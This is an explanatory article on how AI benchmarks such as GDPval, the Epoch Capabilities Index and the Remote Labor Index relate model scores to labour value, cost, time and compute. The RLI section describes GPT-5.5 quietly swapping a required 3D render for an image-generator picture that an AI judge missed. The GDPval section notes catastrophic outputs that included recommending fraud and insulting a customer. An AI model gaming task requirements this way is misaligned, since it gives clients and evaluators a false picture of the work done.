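# Benchmarks and the economics of frontier AI: the value of the work, the cost and time per task, and the power needed for training

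## What do benchmarks, compute and cost measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. At first, developers used benchmarks mainly to check whether a new model did better than the last one. Since 2025, research groups and companies have also used them to estimate what the work of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) is worth, what it costs, how long it takes, and how much computing hardware and electricity it needs. A score includes none of these quantities, so analysts have to combine it with figures for wages, working hours, prices, chip speeds and power ratings. Their estimates can depend on these figures as much as on the score.

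### How scoring works

The simplest scoring rule is a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's answer passes a check. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues of AI systems that do office and technical work, explains that SWE-bench checks software repairs by running tests on the code the model has changed. A pass rate depends on how many tries the model gets. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide on a personal blog, distinguishes "pass@k", at least one success in k tries, from "pass^k", which usually means success in all k. If a model has a 70% chance of success on each of three independent tries, it scores 97% on pass@3 and 34% on pass^3. Pass@3 may suit a mathematician who can recognise a correct proof among three attempts, but a payroll office would care more about pass^3.

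Many tasks have no answer key, so organisers often ask judges to pick the better of two outputs without knowing which model made which. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes Arena, a platform where millions of users rank models this way. Organisers commonly convert the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, and rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 higher than its predecessor, Fable 5, by 130 Elo points. On the conventional Elo scale, the newer model should therefore win about 68% of comparisons with Fable 5. The rating gap does not show whether the wins were narrow, or whether either output was good enough to use.

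A rubric is a list of points that a good answer should contain, and a person or another model awards them one by one. If a rubric for an investment memo has ten points, one of which is the correct revenue figure, a memo that misses only that point scores nine out of ten but may be useless to the client. Grading programs apply a rule the same way every time, but *Understanding AI Benchmarks* notes that they can give correct code a zero for a small formatting slip. Model judges handle nuance better, but they may be biased, and their verdicts vary from run to run.

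All these numbers lack an economic unit. An ordinary pass rate gives a five-minute task the same weight as a two-week one. A model's score can also change when the model has not. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, at a setting below its maximum effort, 65 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. On 9 September, after releasing a new version of the index, it gave the same model 53 points at maximum effort. The value of a lead in points also depends on the work. In Artificial Analysis's index for strategy and operations work, according to The Decoder, Fable 5 led the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12 points and cost $3.48 per task against $0.03. A consultancy might pay the extra $3.45 for a client report but not for sorting e-mail.

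A benchmark score also depends on more than the model. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies those tools, keeps track of earlier steps and carries out the actions the model proposes. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method. Its author bets that small changes to each would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. Although this is not a measurement, it is a good reason to distrust small leads.

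### Saturation and the turn to paid work

Older benchmarks were mostly like exams, with set questions and short answers. Once the best models score close to 100% on such a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, which is called saturation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Most of the rise in scores on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, took less than a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in early 2026. By June, Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version of the tier. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed a score of 98% for that model and called the tier saturated. The revision makes the comparison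 with the earliest score slightly inexact, but it hardly explains a rise of that size.

Harder exam questions therefore stay useful only for a limited time, and a high mark on them doesn't show whether the model can do a job. Test designers began to collect work that somebody had already paid for or timed. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an agent's output to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out and 15.8% with Fable 5. (The newer models also had a stronger harness, so the gain is not due to the model alone.) Agents' Last Exam takes its tasks from projects that human experts had completed in 55 occupations. In an announcement quoted in *AI #172*, the computer scientist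 Dawn Song reported that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell into the same performance group but cost about $15.70 and $3.80 per task, respectively. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take humans. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

A price or completion time for each task lets readers relate a benchmark score to money or time. It also makes the benchmark slower and more expensive to run, because people have to do the work first and, in the Remote Labor Index, judge the results afterwards.

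### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also dealt with saturation by keeping the old benchmarks and combining them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

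The statistical model behind this resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who answered different questions. Each AI model m has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark b has two, a difficulty D and a slope a, which governs how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores. A model's estimated capability rises if it scores well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model with capability 150 should score 50%, one at 160 about 88%, and one at 170 about 98%. The two ten-point steps are equal on the ECI scale, but the first adds about 38 percentage points to the score and the second only about 10, because the benchmark is becoming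 saturated.

The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, because Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Each new result enters the joint fit, so old scores can shift a little. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 in one Epoch AI table and 153.06 in another.

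The highest score in the trend table rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 162.5 in June 2026 (Fable 5). Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so it is practically tied with GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. Epoch AI's September 2026 page "GPT-6 Astra" put that model at 167. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Since then, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have improved by 6. In an analysis going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, but warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

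*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a linear rise on an arbitrary scale. The fit contained no information about dates, so the method does not build in the linear trend. Epoch AI noted that, when the index came out, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. But the index shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and a model that excels in one specialised field may get a low score.

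In November 2026, Epoch AI's researchers tried six models on real tasks from their own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee, even though the six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, by then the two highest models on the ECI. One institute's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result shows that a model can rank first among models and still fall short of a hired person.

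### Tokens, FLOP and gigawatts

An AI model costs money at two stages, training and inference. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers. During inference, the finished model produces an answer.

Customers pay for inference mostly by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A request with 20,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token reply costs 16 cents for the input and 8 cents for the output, or 24 cents in total. An agent that takes fifty steps of that size costs $12. The actual bill may be lower, because developers discount text that the model has already processed. Artificial Analysis puts that discount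 at 90% for GPT-6 Astra.

Models generate tokens through calculations measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 FLOP and a chatbot reply at around 10^14, so one training run uses about as much computing as a trillion replies. The training figure excludes experiments and abandoned models, which use many times as much computing as the final run. A chart in the same guide puts the final run below a quarter of research-and-development compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers.

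FLOP is an amount, like kilometres, and FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometres per hour. If 100,000 chips each sustain 500 trillion FLOP/s, together they sustain 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two million seconds, or about 23 days.

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the energy that one gigawatt delivers in an hour. A data centre that draws 1 GW all day uses 24 GWh. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours per reply, so 24 GWh would cover 40 billion replies. Agents use far more energy per request. The power needed for a training run depends on its length as well as its total FLOP. A developer who can wait twice as long needs roughly half as many chips, and so about half the power.

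### From a score to an economic estimate

Suppose a company wants to know what a model could do for its bookkeeping, and the model passes 60% of the tasks on a benchmark of similar jobs. To use that figure, the company has to assume that the benchmark tasks match its own in difficulty and in how much the agent must find out for itself, which Xu and colleagues call "work openness". Work openness is low in a test with every document in one folder, but may be high in a real set of accounts.

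If a bookkeeper needs four hours at $60 an hour, the human labor for the job costs $240. If the hours and wage are typical, this is a fair guide to what the company could save by automating the job. It is less useful for estimating what the work is worth, because a missed tax deadline can cost far more than four hours' pay and the price of the job may fall once machines can do it.

The comparison also needs the AI's cost and time. The fifty-step agent's $12 is one-twentieth of the bookkeeper's $240, but this assumes that every attempt succeeds and nobody checks the work. If the bookkeeper redoes the 40% that fail, the average cost is $12 + 0.4 × $240 = $108, excluding the cost of identifying the failures. Analysts therefore prefer the cost per accepted result, which is the expected total spending for one usable result, including failed attempts and human review. Time per task should be reported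 alongside it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from OpenAI's own simulations, so a customer who relies on them assumes that the live service runs at the same speed.

To estimate whether a million companies could do the same, an analyst also has to consider hardware and power. This requires assumptions about how close the chips come to their rated speed and how many users share them. FLOP/s alone may be misleading here. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference hardware that also covers memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

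The last steps, use and output, rest on assumptions about people. The company has to adopt the system, trust it with the real accounts and rearrange the bookkeeper's day around it. Even then, the four hours increase output only if the bookkeeper or somebody else uses them for something valuable.

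## How does GDPval compare AI work with professional work?

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to compare AI models with paid professionals on the same assignments. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Economists usually look for the effects of AI in figures on use, productivity and growth, but these figures lag. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and argue that testing models' abilities directly gives earlier notice of AI's effects.

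### The choice of occupations

OpenAI's team began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Real estate was the largest, at 13.8%. The others were government, manufacturing, professional and technical services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. Together the nine account for about three-quarters of US GDP.

GDPval covers 44 mainly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The team picked the five with the largest total wages in each sector, except retail, which had only four. To decide which occupations were digital, they took each occupation's task list from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o model label every task as digital or manual. They then weighted the tasks by frequency, importance and relevance, and an occupation qualified if at least 60%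 of its work was digital. Counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified, at 64%, because answering the telephone counted as digital but greeting customers did not.

GDPval is less closely tied to GDP than its name suggests. Real estate has the largest share of GDP, but the five real estate occupations it includes earn only about $62 billion a year, compared with about $741 billion for the five in professional services. Every occupation also has the same number of tasks, so concierges, with total wages of $1.8 billion, count as much as general and operations managers, with $477 billion. A model's overall score averages across occupations, so it doesn't measure the share of GDP, or of wages, that the model could produce.

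### How professionals wrote the tasks

The team recruited people with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and about one in ten did. In the revised text presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues add that most of the recruits lived in the United States, Britain or Canada and that the minimum pay was $40 an hour.

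Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a document, spreadsheet or drawing, that the professional would hand over. The writers based both on their own work. A general reviewer then checked the task, a reviewer from the same occupation judged whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied, and a third reviewer sent it back until it met the standard. OpenAI's models also flagged possible errors, but the writers made the final decisions. Each task received an average of five human reviews.

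The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, and calls them the gold subset. All scores in this section come from the gold subset.

The team valued each task in dollars by multiplying the time a professional needs for it by the median hourly wage in that occupation. The task writers estimated the times, and reviewers corrected them. In the gold subset, the mean value is $398 and the median is $175, because a few very long tasks (the longest takes 100 hours) pull up the mean. The subset covers 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks counted in the paper.

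### One task, from request to verdict

*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard page from Artificial Analysis, reproduces one request in full. The model must act as the sound technician of a touring band and draw a stage plot, a one-page plan that shows venues where everything goes on stage. The band has five members. Both lead singers wear in-ear monitors but also want to hear their voices through wedges, the floor loudspeakers that face a performer. The drummer also sings, has no in-ear monitors and needs a wedge at about ten o'clock. The guitarist does not sing and wants to hear the guitar through a wedge. The bass player wants a microphone for occasional banter and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs a DI box, an adapter that connects an instrument to the sound system.

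The deliverable is a stage plan, as a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. It must show icons for the amplifiers, microphones, DI boxes, drum kit and monitor wedges, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs side by side at the top. The wedges are numbered counterclockwise from stage right, starting with the bass player's. The model has to keep four microphones, two DI boxes, five wedges and two in-ear feeds consistent between the drawing and the lists. If it swaps two outputs, the plan may still look professional, and the crew will find the mistake at the sound check.

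For the original GDPval scores, a professional from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two sets of unlabelled deliverables, one from the task's writer and one from a model. The grader decides whether the model's work is better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and writes down the reasons. At launch, the team ran each model three times on every task and gave each output to three graders, which made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so graders' pay for a single model would cost over $79,000 even at the minimum wage of $40 an hour.

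The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from an AI model. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers removed the model names from the file names but did not edit the contents.

### The launch results of September 2025

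In the first test, graders judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest rate of the seven models tested. GPT-5 reached 38.8%, according to CoinGeek, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, reached 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. By these figures, the rate rose by a factor of 2.8 from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), describes the rise as more than a doubling in one place and more than a tripling in another.

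Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout and document formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. They also varied by sector, and the strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale work.

Formatting errors accounted for part of GPT-5's deficit. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote longer instructions that told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, and had a second copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by five percentage points, but serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%.

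### GDPval-AA and the scores of 2026

By the 2026 ICLR conference, the best models had passed 50% wins and ties against professionals. A poster there on *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, reports roughly 74% for the top model. The researchers treat 50% as parity, which is slightly generous to the models. If two equally good professionals tied in a fifth of comparisons and split the rest, each would score 60% by this count, which is still well below 74%.

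GDPval-AA, the version run by Artificial Analysis, uses the same 220 tasks but compares two models' outputs with each other, without the professional's deliverable. Every model attempts each task once in the same harness, which lets it run commands and browse the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of AI models picks the better output, and the verdicts go into an Elo rating. Using AI judges makes the test far cheaper to run than OpenAI's. The rating scale is anchored to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort, which is fixed at 1600.

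In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the three are roughly tied. Under the conventional Elo formula, Opus 5.5 should beat the DeepSeek model in about 82% of comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two highest models on the ECI at the time, came sixth with 1830, 36 points behind the leader. At a lower effort setting it scored 1753, a drop of 77 points. No OpenAI model appeared in the top fifteen.

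The current scale has no fixed point for professional work. The previous version used human work as its anchor, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Ratings from different versions cannot be compared. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 points, more than the much newer Opus 5.5 has now. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it samples comparisons and re-anchored the scale, so the lower rating does not show that Opus 5.5 is worse.

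### "100 times faster and 100 times cheaper"

OpenAI also said in its launch announcement that frontier models can complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than industry experts. It noted that these figures cover only the model's running time and the price of its tokens, and leave out the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a real workplace needs. The figures have been repeated more often than this caveat. For example, Artificial Analysis still had the speed claim on its GDPval page in June 2026.

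Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the savings in three ways, using the same formulas for time and money. The formulas have four variables. H is the time or cost for a professional to do the whole task, on average 404 minutes or $361. (The summary table for the same 220 tasks gives a higher mean time, 9.5 hours.) R is the time or cost for a professional to review the model's output, on average 109 minutes or $86. M is the time or cost for the model to do the task, which the paper's ratios imply is about 4.5 minutes or 76 cents for GPT-5. The win rate, w, is used as the probability that the professional accepts the output.

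If the company uses the model's output directly, without checking it, the saving is simply

H / M.

By this formula, GPT-5 is 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than a professional. But the formula has no term for quality, so a fast, cheap model does well even if its work is poor. GPT-4o comes out 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper, although it has by far the lowest win rate of the four models in the calculation.

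In the second case the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time or cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H.

GPT-5's win rate in this calculation is 39%, so the professional has to redo 61% of the tasks. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than the 404 minutes the professional would need alone. The expected cost is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper than the $361 for the professional alone.

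In the third case the professional asks the model again after each failure, up to n times, before giving up and doing the task personally. A second attempt happens only if the first one fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives an expected time or cost of

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)^n) / w + (1 − w)^n × H.

With two attempts, GPT-5's expected time is about 333 minutes. As n grows, the last term approaches zero and the expected time approaches (M + R) / w, which for GPT-5 is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster than the professional alone. The professional then reviews 2.6 attempts on average, which takes about 280 of the 291 minutes.

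| Model | Win rate | Direct use (speed / cost) | One try (speed / cost) | Repeated tries (speed / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× / 5,172× | 0.87× / 0.90× | 0.46× / 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× / 1,265× | 1.02× / 1.06× | 1.06× / 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× / 480× | 1.08× / 1.13× | 1.28× / 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× / 474× | 1.12× / 1.18× | 1.39× / 1.63× |

A value below 1 in the table means that using the model wastes time or money. By these formulas, a try saves time or money only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which for GPT-5's running time is about 28%. GPT-4o is far below that level and o4-mini is just above it. If GPT-5 answered instantly, one try would make the work only 1.14 times faster instead of 1.12. Even a model that always won would make the work only 3.6 times faster, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking its output. A hundredfold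 saving is possible only if nobody checks the output. With the 74% win rate in the 2026 poster and GPT-5's running time, the work would be about 1.85 times faster.

### How solid are these savings?

The formulas count any output that loses to an expert's work as useless, which is often too strict. The team asked other professionals to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a company rejected only the outputs in those two categories, it would reject about 18% of GPT-5's work instead of 61%, and trying the model once per task would make the work a little over twice as fast. A company's savings therefore depend heavily on how good the work needs to be.

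Patwardhan and colleagues give further reasons why their figures may underestimate the models. After a failed attempt, a professional would improve the request, which should make the next attempt more likely to succeed, and would also get quicker at reviewing. The calculation assumes that human work needs no review and is always acceptable. It also uses median wages, although the experts in the study probably cost more. Using higher wages would raise the cost of reviewing the models' work as well as the cost of human work, because the same experts do both.

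Other simplifications make the estimates too favorable to the models. The estimates use one average win rate for all tasks, but the models failed more often on long tasks, which take longest to redo. Using the average is even less reliable when the model gets repeated attempts. Suppose that a model wins 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average win rate is 39%, the same as GPT-5's, so the formula gives every new attempt a 39% chance of success, however many have already failed. But on half of the tasks, no number of attempts would produce a usable result. Real tasks are presumably somewhere between these extremes, so the 1.39 figure is at best a rough guide.

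### Agreement between graders

Agreement between two experts who graded the same output averaged only about 71%. The paper scores each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. Agreement is one minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two graders who chose a winner by coin toss would reach 50%. The authors consider the usual statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, less suited to ordered scores, although versions for ordered scores exist.

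Some of the disagreement between graders is a matter of taste. They could consider style, structure and appearance as well as correctness, and Patwardhan and colleagues present this subjectivity as an advantage because real clients care about such things too. But disagreement also makes the scores harder to interpret. If every comparison had a right answer and each grader independently missed it 18% of the time, two graders would agree in about 70% of cases, which is close to the real figure. Win rates would then range only from 18%, for a model whose work was always worse than the professional's, to 82%, for one whose work was always better.

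GPT-4o scored below 18%, which suggests that real graders don't err so evenly. The study found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement is lower for capable models, and random errors would pull their scores towards 50%. With 1,980 verdicts, chance differences between graders should largely cancel out in a model's total score. Results for a single occupation are much less reliable because they come from only five tasks.

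OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between the experts themselves. The grader's agreement with experts was lower for the outputs of capable OpenAI models. OpenAI links this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers, and doesn't accept the grader as a full substitute for experts. GDPval-AA relies entirely on AI judges. For a similar test, Artificial Analysis says it uses a panel of models from three companies to reduce this bias.

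### What the tasks leave out

A GDPval request contains nearly everything the worker needs to know, so it has little of what Xu and colleagues call work openness. The graders called 89% of the requests well specified. To test how much the supplied context matters, the GDPval team cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out hints on where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates are not comparable with the others.

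The models also can't ask questions or revise a draft. In the stage plot task, for example, the request places the drum kit "center down stage", which means at the front, although drummers normally sit behind the singers. A technician would ask the band about this, but the model can't. OpenAI acknowledges that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, and it plans interactive tasks for later versions. The benchmark also excludes tasks that involve manual work, private personal data, proprietary software, communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge. OpenAI also concedes in its announcement that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. In an interview carried by BusinessGhana, its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, drew the modest conclusion that people in these jobs can hand over some of their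 work and spend the time on more valuable things.

OpenAI also tested whether training could raise GPT-5's GDPval score, and an experimental version did score higher. Such training may well make a model more useful in offices, but it may also raise the score faster than it improves performance on work unlike the 220 public tasks.

The most serious omission may be the cost of rare catastrophic errors. A win rate counts every loss the same, whether the model's report was slightly dull or gave a patient the wrong diagnosis. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that also includes insulting a customer and recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, about one in 55 of all its outputs was catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues say their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes. A company that used every output unchecked would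 save about $360 per task, but an average loss of about $20,000 per catastrophic error would cancel the saving.

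## What do paid projects and day-long assignments show?

OpenAI's team calculated prices for the GDPval tasks, but no client paid those prices. Other designers have tied their benchmarks to money in different ways. Some collected jobs that clients had already paid for. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu timed people at work and estimated what each job would cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis picked fields where it expects AI to earn the most. The best published scores on the three most recent of these benchmarks are below 20 out of 100.

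### Jobs that clients had paid for

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark from early 2025, scores models by the fees clients paid for the same work. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues collected more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, worth $1 million in total and ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In the programming jobs, a model earned the fee if its code passed tests of the working application. In the management jobs, it had to choose the same technical proposal as the manager the client had hired. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000.

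The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a much wider range of freelance work. Its 240 projects are worth $143,991 in total and include product animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The team recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Every project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

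The freelancers reported the prices and hours themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such reports may be biased, but consider them fairly realistic because the hours correlate well with the pay. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation, so the total is probably a little low.

Three evaluators independently compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the agent passes. It passes if its work fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The agent may leave out minor things that the freelancer also left out. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

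The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The other checks are more convincing. The team re-examined every project that the evaluators had passed, and two authors re-graded a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

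### From 2.5% to 15.8%

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus passed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. GPT-5 passed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, $1,180 against $858.

Mazeika and colleagues also treat the projects like the basket of goods in a price index. For each project they take the freelancer's price or the cost of the cheapest AI system that passed, whichever is lower, and calculate

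fall in price = 1 − (sum of these lower prices) / (sum of the freelancers' prices).

If every AI system fails a project, the project still costs what the freelancer charges. Even if Manus had worked for free, its six successes would have lowered the price of the basket by only 1.2%.

Many failures were crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or empty files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Others drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and web charts.

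By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, from The Decoder, reports that this figure covered only 218 of the projects. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. It gives no margin of error, but if the projects were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 21%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current rate may well be higher.

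The setup also improved a great deal after the launch. At first, agents had one hour per project and little useful software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours, supplies more than 30 professional programs, and has a second agent criticise the work until that agent approves it or the budget runs out. The newer models can therefore be compared more fairly with each other than with the launch results. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3% in conditions similar to Fable 5's, except that Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

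The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models until its pass rate matched the human one, about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. One of these projects required GPT-5.5 to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made the picture with an image generator instead. A judge who looks only at the picture will miss the substitution. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so tests such as GDPval-AA that rely on AI judges may be better at ranking models than at measuring how much of their work is usable.

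### Recorded hours and estimated prices

Most office tasks never appear on a freelance platform, so they have no market price. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Baidu, estimates prices for such tasks. Office workers proposed 1,715 tasks from their own jobs, and experts selected 100 that were long and had a clear result, such as a finished spreadsheet or presentation.

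At least two people then did each task without help from AI, and a third did it too if their times differed substantially. Pay depended on quality, to discourage rushed work. The recorded labour time is the average of the two shortest valid times, which comes to 2.32 hours per task. Leaving out slow attempts makes the workers look faster than a typical employee.

For about 20% of the tasks, the people who proposed them could name a price from similar jobs they had outsourced. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price. The team dropped the highest or lowest estimate if its gap from the middle one was at least twice the other gap. With estimates of $5, $6 and $12, the gaps are $1 and $6, so the team would drop the $12 and set the price at $5.50. The average price across all tasks is $6.86.

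A computer program scores the finished files, using about 20 checks per task for the content and two for usability:

score = U × max(0, points earned − penalties) / maximum points.

U is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise. For example, a report that earns 14 of 20 possible points and loses 4 for damage to the original document scores 50%. If the file does not open, the report scores zero.

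The best model, GLM-5.2, averaged 17.91 out of 100, compared with 27.79 for people. The researchers tested five Chinese models and none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results are weak evidence about the frontier. The human score is surprisingly low, given that it counts only the best human attempt at each task, and even these attempts scored zero on 29% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the work, but the grading program may also reject files that an employer would accept, although the team calibrated it against expert grades.

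Weighting the tasks by price changed the order of the models. Qwen3.7-Plus was slightly behind GLM-5.2 on the unweighted average but came first on the weighted one because it did relatively well on the more expensive tasks.

The dollar value of an hour of human work differs greatly between benchmarks. It is about $3 in OmegaUse-OfficeVal, for which Baidu's team priced junior office work in China, about $21 in the RLI, which uses freelance fees, and about $54 in GDPval's calculation of savings, which uses median US wages.

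### GDPx and the choice of valuable fields

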